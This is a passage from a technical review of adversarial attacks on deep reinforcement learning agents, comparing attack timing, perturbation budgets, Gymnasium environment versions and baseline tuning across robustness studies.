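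Rathbun and colleagues restrict their attacks to superficial changes and give a condition under which a norm ball contains only such changes. They assign every possible image to the state shown in the closest clean image. A ball of radius ε around a clean image stays within one state's images if ε is at most half the smallest distance between two clean images. This condition is hard to meet for a robot that moves smoothly, because neighboring positions can produce nearly identical images.

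Other recent work deliberately changes what the image shows. Chen, Liu and Katz cite a 2026 method by Sun, Liu and colleagues that uses diffusion models, a type of image generator, to produce realistic observations with a different meaning from the originals. A low return under such an attack does not necessarily mean the policy is fragile. A convincing picture of the ball in another place correctly shows a different state, and even a policy that ignores all superficial noise would act on it.

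## Where and how often the adversary acts

A norm and a value of ε limit the size of a single perturbation. A threat model also has to specify how many perturbations the adversary may make in an episode, and whether it acts on observations, actions or the environment. Most results so far come from adversaries that alter the observation at every step. Studies that use other rules state budgets that can rarely be converted into one another.

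### Timing rules

Let kₜ be 1 if the adversary attacks at step t and 0 otherwise. The agent sees sₜ + kₜδₜ. A timing rule limits the sequence k₁, k₂, and so on. The table shows five such rules applied to an episode of 1,000 steps.

| Timing rule | Example | Attacked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | the usual MuJoCo tests | 1,000 |
| Random share | each step with probability 0.25 | about 250 |
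| Fixed interval | every 50th step | 20 |
| Selected moments | whenever a score passes a threshold | depends on the agent |
| Total allowance | any 5 steps | at most 5 |

Some of these rules can be ranked. An adversary that may attack at every step, but need not, can imitate all the others. One that may choose any 20 steps can imitate one that attacks every 50th step. An adversary limited to every 50th step can imitate one limited to every 100th, but one limited to every 30th step cannot imitate one limited to every 50th, even though it can attack more often.

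Attacks at the same average rate can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose a Pong agent loses a point if the adversary disturbs it at any of the five steps before the ball arrives. An adversary that attacks every tenth step, starting at a random step, lands an attack in this window half the time. One that attacks each step with probability 0.1 does so 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). One that chooses when to attack does so every time, and may need fewer attacks overall.

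### Attacks that choose their moments

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, were among the first to test how often an adversary needs to act. They attacked a Pong agent trained with A3C, using FGSM perturbations with a budget of 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness level. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little damage, but computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. "Every tenth frame" can therefore describe a weak attack or a strong one, depending on whether it refers to how often frames are perturbed or how often perturbations are computed.

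Their third attack perturbed a frame only when the agent's value estimate exceeded 1.4, a sign that the agent was about to score. It perturbed about 120 frames per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, but was much more effective.

*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) perturbs each observation with a fixed probability during training and inaccurately credits the idea to Kos and Song. Kos and Song used fixed intervals and a value threshold to decide when to attack, and their target was an agent that had finished training.

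Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, timed their attacks by how strongly the agent prefers one action over another:

c(s) = (probability of the most likely action) − (probability of the least likely action).

The adversary attacks when c(s) is at least the threshold β, and tries to make the agent take its least preferred action. In Pong, c(s) is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle and small when the ball is far away. On five Atari games, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.007, attacking 25% of the steps lowered scores as much, on average, as attacking all of them.

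Lin and colleagues' formal problem caps the number of attacks per episode, but the threshold β does not enforce that cap. At the same β, an agent with more even action probabilities faces fewer attacks, so a defense that evens them out can look robust only because it is attacked less often. For a DQN, c also depends on the scale of the rewards, because the attack first converts estimated values into probabilities. With two actions whose values differ by Δ, c = tanh(Δ/2), so a difference of 0.5 gives c = 0.24, while a difference of 5 gives 0.99. Comparisons between agents should therefore use the same attack rate, as Lin and colleagues' plots do, rather than the same β.

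Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of attacked steps much further by planning ahead. Their critical point attack works as follows:

1. Train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. At each step, predict where the agent will be M steps later without an attack.
3. Predict the same for every sequence of N wrong actions that the adversary could induce.
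4. Attack if one of these outcomes differs from the normal one by more than a threshold. Otherwise, wait one step and repeat.

A function written for each task measures the difference, using a quantity such as a car's distance from the center of the road. One attacked step was enough in the driving simulator TORCS, and two were enough in Pong and Breakout. A second method, the antagonist attack, needs no such function because it trains a network to choose when to attack. It took fewer than five attacked steps on four MuJoCo tasks.

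Lin and colleagues' figure of 25% of an episode is the share of steps needed to match a full attack over a whole game, while Sun, Zhang and colleagues' figure of two steps is the number needed for one successful attack. The difference between them therefore doesn't show how much attacks improved. In Pong, a missed ball gives the opponent one point and a game lasts until one side has 21, so two steps are probably enough to make the agent lose a point but not the game. The planning also assumes that the adversary can induce any action it wants. That may hold for an undefended agent, but for a well-defended one there may be no perturbation within ε that produces the required action.

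### Long attacks and slow attacks

Attacks can also be spread out or concentrated in long runs. Havens and colleagues describe this with two probabilities: m, that a clean step follows a clean one, and n, that a clean step follows an attacked one. In the long run, the attacked share of steps is

(1 − m)/(1 − m + n),

and an attack lasts 1/n steps on average. The table shows two of their settings for an ordinary PPO agent. Returns are normalized so that 1 is roughly the return without attacks.

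| m and n | Attacked share | Average attack | Return in training, with attacks | Return in tests, without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 and 0.005 | 50% | 200 steps | 0.238 | 0.471 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 2 steps | 0.749 | 0.787 |

The attacked share is the same, but the agent's training return is three times as high when the attacks are short. The agent kept learning throughout, so these figures measure damage to training, and a finished policy might respond differently.

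In other work, "periodic" refers to a much longer time scale. Liu and colleagues tested their adaptive method, PROTECTED, on Ant with PA-AD attacks that switched on and off, either periodically or at random. The switching apparently happened between episodes, since the method selects its policy once per episode. An agent in such a test may face an attack at every step of one episode and none in the next.

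Another type of budget limits how fast a perturbation can change. Liang and colleagues, who also developed WocaR-RL, studied such temporally coupled perturbations in their work on GRAD, which treats robust training as a game between agent and adversary. For an ℓ∞ budget, the two limits are

|δₜ,ᵢ| ≤ ε and |δₜ,ᵢ − δₜ₋₁,ᵢ| ≤ ε′

for every reading i. The second limit suits a sensor that drifts, since its error at one step is close to its error at the previous one. With ε = 0.15 and ε′ = 0.03, the adversary needs ten steps to move a reading's error from +0.15 to −0.15. If ε′ is at least 2ε, the second limit has no effect. If ε′ is 0, the adversary can only choose one error and keep it for the whole episode.

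Adding the second limit cannot lower the worst-case return, but the test can still be severe. In the Hopper experiment by Chen, Liu and Katz, a constant error of 0.4 in a single reading reduced the agent's return by 88%. Neither a slow adversary nor one with few attacks is stronger in general. The slow adversary can disturb every step, but if ε′ is smaller than ε, it cannot produce a full-sized error for one step and then remove it.

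### The frequency experiment on Ant

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used their benchmark suite, *Robust Gymnasium*, to vary the strength and frequency of attacks on a PPO agent in Ant-v4. In the first test, an adversary altered the agent's actions every 50 steps with a strength of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, and returns fell as the strength increased. In the second, the strength was fixed at 0.15, and attacks every 50 steps reduced returns more than attacks every 100 steps.

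In a full episode of 1,000 steps, these frequencies mean 20 and 10 attacks, or 2% and 1% of the agent's decisions. Even such rare attacks visibly lowered the return. However, the two tests do not show whether doubling the strength or the frequency does more harm. Judging by the labels on the results, the first test altered actions and the second altered observations. Gu and colleagues also describe the order of the returns without giving figures.

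The same paper also tests attacks in which a large language model generates false observations for an Ant agent. Attacks every 100 steps again did more damage than attacks every 500. Under the example prompt, the language model should add noise if the latest reward is higher than the previous one. If the model follows this instruction, it can attack less often than the stated frequency.

### Few large perturbations or many small ones

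Suppose one paper allows a perturbation of up to 0.15 at every tenth step and another allows up to 0.05 at every step. The first has a larger ε, but the second lets the adversary act more often, so neither threat model contains the other, and which one is harder depends on the agent.

Agent A reacts to each reading separately and fails if any reading is off by more than 0.1. Agent B averages its last ten readings and fails if the average is off by more than 0.03.

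| Attack | Largest single error | Largest ten-step average | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 at every tenth step | 0.15 | 0.015 | fails | copes |
| 0.05 at every step | 0.05 | 0.05 | copes | fails |

A single number for the whole episode would hide this difference. Adding up the errors over 1,000 steps gives 15 for the first attack and 50 for the second, so the second looks more than three times as large. The episode budget of Kumar and colleagues instead takes the square root of the summed squares, which gives 1.50 and 1.58, so the attacks look nearly equal. Both rules are valid ways to define a budget, but neither can be used to predict which agent will fail.

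Episode length also affects how heavily an agent is attacked. With an attack every 50 steps, a Hopper agent that stays upright for 1,000 steps faces 20 attacks, while one that falls after 300 steps faces only six. If the adversary is instead limited to five attacks per episode, those attacks affect a larger share of the steps in a short episode than in a long one.

### How long one step lasts

A step is one decision by the agent. Its duration depends on the frame skip, which is the number of simulator frames for which the software repeats each action. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and many agents act once every four frames. An attack every ten steps then occurs every 0.67 seconds, compared with every 0.17 seconds for an agent that acts on every frame.

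Step length also varies among the simulated robots. By default, one step lasts 0.008 seconds on Hopper and 0.05 seconds on Ant, so "every 50 steps" means every 0.4 seconds on Hopper and every 2.5 seconds on Ant. Frame skip also affects the strength of an attack on actions, because the simulator repeats the altered action until the agent's next decision.

When frames are stacked, an altered frame stays in the agent's input for several steps. With a stack of four, altering every tenth new frame affects 40% of the observations. Altering every fourth affects all of them, although a paper could correctly report the attack frequency as 25%.

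### Budgets for actions

Sun and colleagues, who developed PA-AD, point out that attacks on observations and attacks on actions both effectively replace the agent's policy with a different one. This view is helpful, but it does not show how to convert one budget into the other. Suppose an observation error of ε can change an agent's action by at most L · ε, where L is the policy's sensitivity. At ε = 0.075, the limit is 0.15 for an agent with L = 2 and 1.5 for one with L = 20. An agent that ignores its observations has L = 0, so observation attacks cannot affect it, but it is as exposed as any other agent to attacks on its actions.

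Tessler and colleagues proposed two budgets for actions in 2019. In one, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the other, the environment executes a weighted mix of the two actions at every step. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, another benchmark suite, implement the mix as

executed action = α · (agent's action) + (1 − α) · (adversary's action).

Here α is the agent's weight, whereas in the first budget it measures the adversary's influence. A value of 0.9 therefore means a weak adversary here but a very strong one in the first budget. The software component that computes this mix is called "ProbabilisticActionRobust", which could make a reader expect random replacement.

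The two budgets also change the robot's torques differently. Suppose torques range from −1 to 1, the agent chooses 0.8 and the adversary chooses −1. If the adversary has a weight of 0.1, the robot receives 0.62 at every step. If it has a replacement probability of 0.1, the robot receives 0.8 nine times out of ten and −1 the rest of the time. The average is 0.62 in both cases, so the choice is again between many small disturbances and a few large ones.

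Even with a fixed weight, the size of the perturbation depends on the agent's behavior. At a weight of 0.1, the adversary can change a torque of 0 by up to 0.1 and a torque of 1 by up to 0.2. An agent that often uses full torque therefore faces a stronger adversary than one that uses little torque.

### The same percentage for observations and actions

Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, tested whether attacks on observations and attacks on actions are comparable when their budgets are set to the same percentage of the observations or actions. They attacked agents trained with five standard algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks. Most of their attacks followed simple rules, such as pushing every value toward the opposite sign.

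At budgets of 25% and 50%, observation attacks did as much damage as action attacks, and sometimes more. Beyond 50%, action attacks did more because the damage from observation attacks leveled off. On HalfCheetah, observation attacks caused their steepest loss between 0 and 10%, where action attacks still had little effect. No fixed factor for converting between observation and action budgets therefore fits both small and large budgets.

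The algorithms' robustness ranking also changed. SAC was among the most robust under the simple attacks, but a gradient-based attack on its actions caused a large drop in performance even at a small budget. On Ant, pushing actions toward the opposite sign raised the return for most algorithms, which suggests caution about simple attacks in general. Setting the budget as a percentage of the current value also prevents the adversary from changing any reading that is 0, as most of Ant's readings are.

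### Forces on the robot's body

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. The agent trains against an adversary that pushes on the robot's body, so the budget is a limit on force. Zouitine and colleagues provide versions of this setup in which each component of the force lies between −3 and 3. The adversary controls two components on Hopper (both acting on the foot), four on the two-legged Walker, and six on Ant and HalfCheetah.

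The same force has very different effects on different robots. The suite lists a normal torso mass of 0.33 for Ant and 6.36 for HalfCheetah. If each torso were a free body, a force of 3 would accelerate Ant's at 9.1 m/s², almost as much as gravity, and HalfCheetah's at 0.47 m/s². The joints and legs complicate the actual motion, but a limit of 3 clearly allows a much larger disturbance to Ant.

A force on the robot has no equivalent in an observation budget because, unlike a false observation, it changes the robot's true state. Even an agent with perfect sensors has to recover from it.

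### Changing the starting state

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) let the adversary rearrange the environment before the episode begins. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks, here controlled by one agent, make and serve soup. The adversary can put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or put onions into an empty pot. The budget is the number of changes, and every changed state must be reachable in normal play.

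The adversary acts only once, but the onion stays on the counter until someone moves it, so the attack can affect every later observation. It would be one of the smallest possible attacks by number of attacked steps, yet the change to the agent's input could be very large. If that input marks an onion with 1 and an empty counter with 0, a single onion exceeds any ℓ∞ budget below 1.

Wang and Liu found that such changes greatly reduced the rewards of standard agents, and that existing robust training methods might not help. Their attack uses the agent's gradients to estimate the effect of each change, then combines the most promising ones without trying every combination. A more thorough search might find arrangements that reduce rewards further. An extra onion, unlike a false observation, is a real ingredient, so a sufficiently adaptable agent might benefit from it.

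### Ranges of mass, friction and gravity

Tests of changed dynamics usually replace ε with an uncertainty set, which gives a range for each physical parameter. The hardest sets in RRLS vary three parameters at once. The last column below is calculated from the suite's normal values.

| Task and parameter | Normal value | Tested range | Multiple of normal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 9.1 |
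| Ant, front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.25 to 75 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.4 | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.25 to 10 |
| HalfCheetah, torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1 to 7.0 | 0.02 to 1.1 |
| Hopper, friction | 1.00 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.1 to 3 |
| Hopper, torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 0.85 |

These ranges make for very different tests, even though they look similar in absolute terms. One of Ant's legs can become 75 times as heavy as normal, while HalfCheetah's torso can become only 10% heavier.

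The Hopper range does not include the normal torso mass, so an agent trained on the normal robot is tested only on lighter ones. Its worst-case return over the set can therefore exceed its clean return. The suite's simpler Hopper test varies only friction and keeps the normal torso mass. The three-parameter test does not include those settings, so it is not guaranteed to be harder.

Robust-Gymnasium changes other properties of the same robots. Its Ant tests draw wind values between 0.8 and 1.2 and gravity values between 9.81 and 19.82. Normal gravity is the lowest value in that range, so these tests don't test robustness to weaker gravity. The Hopper tests vary torso length from 0.3 to 0.5 and foot length from 0.29 to 0.49. Two papers could both report that an Ant agent is "robust to changed dynamics" when one tested heavier legs and the other stronger gravity.

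Timing also matters when the adversary perturbs the dynamics. In a static test the parameters stay fixed for an episode, while in a dynamic test an adversary may change them at every step. If the adversary may also keep them fixed, the dynamic test is at least as hard as the static one over the same parameter ranges. The two tests have the same worst case under certain idealized conditions, but Zouitine and colleagues note that most realistic problems, including those in their suite, do not meet these conditions.

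Zouitine and colleagues also ran two trained agents, each against the adversary it had trained with. On HalfCheetah, RARL scored −74 and NR-MDP, the method based on mixed actions, scored 10,990. They warn against ranking the methods by these results because the adversaries had different powers. The warning is justified, since RARL's lowest return on HalfCheetah was higher than NR-MDP's in a shared static test of changed masses and friction.

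### The minimum or the average of a grid

For the static test, Zouitine and colleagues divided each parameter range into evenly spaced values and ran the agents on every combination. They reported the lowest and average returns over this grid. The methods all build on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Domain randomization trains on parameters drawn at random from the ranges, while M2TD3 trains against an adversary that picks harmful ones.

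The scores below are averages over five tasks. In each column, 0 is the result of ordinary TD3 and 1 is that of M2TD3.

| Method | Lowest return on the grid | Average return on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 has the best minimum and domain randomization has the best average, and each was trained to improve the statistic it leads on. RARL has a better minimum than ordinary TD3 but a worse average, so a paper could use the same runs to present it as an improvement or a failure.

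Some of these gaps are uncertain because scores vary widely between training runs. On Hopper, for example, the minimum scores are 1.00 ± 0.65 for M2TD3 and 0.86 ± 0.82 for domain randomization. The reversal is clearest on Ant, where M2TD3 scores 1.00 on both measures, while domain randomization scores 0.06 ± 0.16 on the minimum and 1.65 ± 0.05 on the average.

The grid affects both statistics. Suppose the tested friction range is 0.1 to 3.0, and an agent earns 500 at values below 0.2 and 3,000 at all others.

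| Friction values tested | Lowest return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 3, including both ends | 500 | 2,167 |
| 10, including both ends | 500 | 2,750 |
| 10, at the middle of equal intervals | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Every value in the range | 500 | 2,914 |

The third grid starts at 0.245 and misses the weakness. The minimum on a grid is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case return over the range, just as the return under a particular attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return within an observation budget. Widening the range cannot raise the true minimum, but it can raise or lower the average, depending on whether the added conditions are easy or hard.

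If two papers published the return at every grid point, readers could compare their agents on the conditions both had tested, even if the full ranges differed. A single minimum or average does not allow this because it does not show which part of the range produced it.

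## Environment versions and training setups

Researchers can also accidentally change a task's physics by installing a newer release. Developers have revised Hopper, Ant and the other simulated robots several times since 2016, so two papers with identical threat models may have tested different versions of the same robot. The agents may also differ before any attack, because each group trains with its own software and settings.

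### What a version number means

Most of these tasks now come from Gymnasium, an open-source library that continues OpenAI's Gym. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a registry in which each environment has a name and a version number, as in Hopper-v4. By convention, developers raise the number whenever they change how the environment behaves.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, describes the main revisions in its changelogs and in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, its announcement of the latest version. In the table, mujoco-py and mujoco are software packages that connect Python programs to the simulator.

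| Version | Connection to the simulator | Changes that can affect robustness figures |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | – | time limit of the robot tasks raised to 1,000 steps |
| v2 | mujoco-py 1.50 or later | new simulator release |
| v3 | mujoco-py | users can change reward weights, starting noise and the robot model |
| v4 | mujoco 2.1.3 or later | Ant loses its contact forces by default; Humanoid's contact penalty is always 0 because of a bug |
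| v5 | mujoco 2.3.3 or later | Ant regains contact forces; Ant and Humanoid lose inputs that were always 0; corrected rewards; corrected foot friction on Walker2d |

These revisions changed the number of inputs on two of the usual tasks.

| Task | v2 and v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Walker2d and HalfCheetah | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Ant | 111 | 27 | 105 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 376 | 348 |

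According to the changelog on the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, Ant's inputs consist of 27 positions and velocities plus six contact-force values for each body. Versions 2 and 3 counted the fixed world as a fourteenth body, although its six values were always 0, and v5 leaves it out. Version 5 also removed 28 similar constant inputs from Humanoid, according to the *Humanoid* page. Removing the constants from these tasks made PPO training 5 to 7% faster.

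A reader can often identify the version of Ant from its number of inputs, even if a paper does not state the version. This does not work for Walker2d, where the most relevant change is in the robot itself. Before v5, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, but in v5 both have 1.9.

A Walker2d policy trained in v4 loads in v5 without an error, but the robot's right foot has about twice as much friction in v5. If researchers download v4 agents and compare them in v5 with their own agents trained in v5, only the v4 agents face this change. Part of the v4 agents' performance loss under attack could come from the difference in friction.

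### The same budget on Ant-v4 and Ant-v5

If one group tests an Ant agent in v4 and another tests one in v5, both with the default settings and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 on normalized inputs, the adversary in v5 can alter almost four times as many inputs.

To see how this could affect the attacked return, take a very simple policy that computes one joint torque as a weighted sum of its inputs. The largest shift an adversary can cause is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Let each of the 27 positions and velocities have a weight of 0.1, and let the v5 agent also give each of the 78 contact forces a weight of 0.02. The largest shift is then

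0.15 × 27 × 0.1 = 0.41 in v4, and
0.15 × (27 × 0.1 + 78 × 0.02) = 0.64 in v5.

The contact forces have small weights but still increase the adversary's influence by more than half. If the agent gave them no weight, the two shifts would be equal. The extra inputs therefore lower the worst-case return only for agents that rely on them in a way an adversary can exploit, not for the best possible policy.

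The clean return also changes, because v5 subtracts a penalty for contact forces that v4 omits by default. The penalty is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared forces, each limited to between −1 and 1. With 78 forces, it lowers the return by at most 0.039 per step, or 39 points in a full episode. Version 5 also no longer gives the bonus for staying healthy on a step when the robot is unhealthy. An episode normally ends at that step, so this change lowers the return by at most one point on Ant.

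| At ε = 0.15 | Ant-v4 | Ant-v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the adversary can alter | 27 | 105 |
| Greatest ℓ2 length of the perturbation | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Greatest shift in the example torque | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Greatest contact penalty per episode | 0 | 39 |

The new reward rules account for less than 1% of the clean return for an agent that earns 5,000 points. The extra inputs could matter more, since an agent that senses ground contact may learn a different gait. The reader cannot correct for this effect because it depends on what each agent learned.

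### Differences between environments with the same number

Environments with the same version number can still behave differently. In Ant-v2 and Ant-v3, the contact forces can all be 0 if the user has installed a newer simulator release. JamesKCS (2022) ran 10 million steps with random actions, and all 84 contact inputs stayed at 0 (*Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*). In an earlier GitHub discussion, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users reported the same problem on Humanoid and pointed out that it also changes the reward. The Farama Foundation recommends a mujoco-py release older than 2.0 for results with contact forces.

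This bug could matter more when the agent is under attack. An adversary that perturbs normalized inputs can still change the constant ones, and the agent may react to those changes through untrained weights. A defense that penalizes reactions to perturbations would shrink those weights. Some of a defended agent's lead on Ant-v2 could therefore come from learning to ignore the constant inputs, and that part would disappear in v4. Zhang and colleagues used Ant-v2 with 111 inputs in their 2020 tests, so how to interpret their Ant results depends partly on which simulator release they had installed.

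Humanoid has a similar problem. Gym 0.21.0 slightly changed the robot model in v2 and v3 without changing the version numbers, and the Farama Foundation warns that training results from before and after that release are not comparable. The 2020 Humanoid results predate it, so anyone who reruns "Humanoid-v2" with Gym 0.21.0 or later is using the changed model.

Environments with the same name can differ between packages. The documentation of EnvPool, which runs many environments in parallel, lists 27 inputs for both Ant-v4 and Ant-v5 under *Mujoco (gym)*, while Gymnasium's Ant-v5 has 105 by default. Smaller differences arise between simulator releases, which may do the same arithmetic in a different order, as the Farama Foundation notes. The resulting rounding errors should average out over many episodes, but they can make a single episode impossible to repeat exactly.

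### Falling over and running out of time

Gymnasium reports a fall as termination and the end of the time limit as truncation, but the older Gym did not clearly distinguish them. Towers and colleagues explain that the difference affects how training software should value the final state. After a fall, the value is 0 because there is no more reward to collect. If time runs out, the agent could have continued, so the software should use an estimate of the reward still to come.

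If a Hopper agent earns 3 points per step and γ is 0.99, its discounted future reward when time runs out is 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 points. Software that treats the time limit as a fall sets this to 0. The error is smaller at earlier steps, but 100 steps before the end it is still 110 points. Hopper's observations do not include the time, so the value network is trained on contradictory examples, in which the same posture is worth 300 points early in the episode and almost nothing near the end.

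The mistake can also weaken attacks that must themselves be trained, such as Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. An attacker with poor value estimates may miss damaging perturbations, which would make the agent look more robust. Two studies could therefore run the same attack in the same version of Hopper and get different returns because their software handles the time limit differently.

### Sticky actions, frame skip and lives in Atari

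Version numbers mean something else for Atari games. The table shows the default settings behind several names for Pong.

| Name | Chance that the previous action repeats | Frames per action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong-v0 | 25% | 2 to 4, at random |
| Pong-v4 | 0 | 2 to 4, at random |
| PongDeterministic-v4 | 0 | 4 |
| PongNoFrameskip-v4 | 0 | 1 |
| ALE/Pong-v5 | 25% | 4 |

The repeats are called sticky actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) recommended them because an agent can otherwise do well in a deterministic game by memorizing a sequence of moves. Each frame has an independent 25% chance of repeating the previous action. If the agent chooses an action on every frame, a quarter of its choices have no effect. If each choice lasts four frames, the previous action still carries over into a quarter of the choices, but it takes up only 8% of all frames on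 average.

Sticky actions disturb both the clean return and the attacked one. They can help an adversary because a harmful action may continue into the next decision. They can also hinder attacks that plan several steps ahead, such as the critical point attack, by making the game harder to predict.

The environment's name still may not tell readers the frame skip, because many researchers start from the "NoFrameskip" version and add their own software to repeat each action four times. This also makes training lengths ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues report training on Atari for 6 million frames in the main text and 6 million steps in the appendix. With four frames per step, 6 million steps would be 24 million frames.

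Their agents also saw one frame at a time instead of the usual stack of four, so the adversary had fewer pixels to alter, but the agents had no information about motion.

The third setting is whether losing a life ends the episode. Machado and colleagues recommended ending it only when the game is over. The setting affects RoadRunner and BankHeist but not Pong and Freeway, which have no lives. A study that ends test episodes at the first lost life leaves out the points the agent would have scored with its remaining lives. Some software ends episodes at a lost life only during training, which teaches the agent to avoid losing lives but keeps reported scores on the scale of a full game.

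### Versions in the robustness papers

| Study and agents | Version named | What this settles or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, DDPG | Hopper-v2 and Ant-v2 | whether Ant's contact forces worked is open |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, PPO | none in the list of settings | 376 inputs on Humanoid rule out v5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, DQN | none in the list of settings | sticky actions, frame skip and the rule on lives are open |
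| Gu and colleagues, 2025, PPO | Ant-v4 in the test of attack frequency | 27 inputs if they kept the default |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026, PPO | none; the paper cites Gymnasium | any version from v2 to v5 is possible |
| Mohan and colleagues, 2026, DQN, PPO and SAC | LunarLander-v2 and highway-v0 | 8 and 25 inputs |

ATLA shares code with SA-PPO, so its 2021 results probably come from the same environment versions as SA-PPO's 2020 results. If so, papers that reuse ATLA's agents must either use those versions too or test the agents in a different version from the one they were trained in.

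The entry for Andam and colleagues lacks an environment version, which is unfortunate because their search for attacks is so thorough. The version could not be inferred from the agents' input sizes, because the three tasks, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, have the same number of inputs in every version. Mohan and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the full environment name into the settings of each evaluation. Gu and colleagues build their suite on Gymnasium's eleven MuJoCo tasks, but the number of inputs to an Ant agent trained in that suite depends on the version and on whether contact forces are switched on.

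### The same method in two implementations

Two groups can also train the same method differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) compared several public implementations of the same algorithms, including DDPG, on the same MuJoCo tasks and found very different returns. Libraries are better now, but robustness papers still show similar gaps.

The 2020 and 2026 studies both trained PPO with the SA-PPO penalty for 2 million steps. They used the same perturbation budgets and a network with two layers of 64 units, and they computed the penalty from guaranteed bounds on the network's output.

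| Mean or typical return | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Andam and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, clean | 3,704 | 3,555 |
| Hopper, Robust Sarsa | 1,236 | 1,363 |
| Walker2d, clean | 4,487 | 6,129 |
| Walker2d, Robust Sarsa | 2,168 | 803 |

The 2020 and 2026 results agree well on Hopper. On Walker2d, the 2026 agent's clean return is 37% higher than the 2020 agent's, but it keeps 13% of its clean return under Robust Sarsa, compared with 48% for the 2020 agent. The 2026 study trained 432 Robust Sarsa attackers per agent, which could explain part of the lower attacked return. The number of attackers cannot affect the clean return, so that difference must come from training, the choice of agent, the environment or how the study summarized its episodes.

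The corrected friction in v5 could explain the faster Walker2d agent, since it affects Walker2d and not Hopper. I would not put much weight on this explanation, because Andam and colleagues also searched over learning rates and selected agents partly by their clean returns, and either could have produced a faster agent. The paper doesn't name its environment version, so readers can't tell whether the agent was trained with the corrected friction.

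The difference affects how large an improvement looks. RaC-SA, the 2026 study's version of SA-PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty, has a lowest attacked return of 3,866 on Walker2d. This is 3,465 points above the SA-PPO agent in the same table, but only 1,790 above the 2,076 that the 2020 paper reported for its SA-PPO agent. The second comparison is unfair to RaC-SA because it faced a much larger search for attacks, but the 3,465-point gap partly reflects how fragile that particular SA-PPO agent was.

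### Stronger and weaker baselines

Zhang and colleagues report that they deliberately reduced their own method's improvement over PPO on Humanoid by tuning PPO's learning rates. The PPO settings they took from an earlier study gave a clean return of only about 2,000 after 10 million steps, and better learning rates raised it to about 5,000. Their method, SA-PPO, did not need the new settings to reach a high return.

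| Humanoid baseline | Clean return | Lead of the best SA-PPO agent (6,624) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the original settings | about 2,000 | about 4,600, or 230% |
| PPO with new learning rates | 5,271 | 1,353, or 26% |

Without the extra search, SA-PPO would have appeared to more than triple the clean return. The later figure is a much better estimate of what the method adds, but it may not be final, because further tuning might have helped either agent.

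A weak baseline may look robust if a paper reports return under attack as a share of clean return. If the paper reports that return in points instead, the weak baseline makes any competent defense look like a large improvement.

The undefended baseline can determine the physical size of the perturbations. In the 2020 DDPG tests, Zhang and colleagues normalized the perturbations with standard deviations computed from the undefended agent's data. This gave all the DDPG agents on a task the same physical budget, which makes their comparison fairer, but a different undefended agent would have changed the test for all of them. A faster one, for example, would probably have led to larger perturbations to the observed velocities at the same ε.

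### How long to train

Zhang and colleagues noticed that PPO agents in the earlier study were still improving when training stopped, so they trained for longer. Stopping early would make a defense look worse if it slows learning and better if it speeds learning up, as the SA-PPO penalty seems to do on Humanoid.

Agents trained for the same number of steps can also use different amounts of computing time. On the same type of graphics card, a standard DQN took about 15 hours to train, while SA-DQN took 40 or 50 depending on how it computed the penalty. In that time, the standard DQN could have trained on 16 to 20 million frames instead of 6 million. Zhang and colleagues say DQN papers usually train on 20 million frames and acknowledge that their shorter training may have lowered their clean scores.

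More training could have raised the standard agents' clean scores on RoadRunner and BankHeist, but not on Pong, where the score was already perfect. It probably would not have helped these agents much under attack, since the Pong agent lost every point when attacked despite its perfect clean score.

Network size varies as well. The Hopper policies in the 2020 paper have about 5,000 weights when trained with PPO and about 125,000 with DDPG. Their clean returns are nearly equal (3,168 and 3,302), and the best attacks lowered them to 733 and 606. The training algorithms also differ, so these figures cannot show whether size affects robustness. Testing that would require training one algorithm at several sizes in one version of Hopper and attacking every agent with equal strength.

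## Attack effort, choice of agent and statistics

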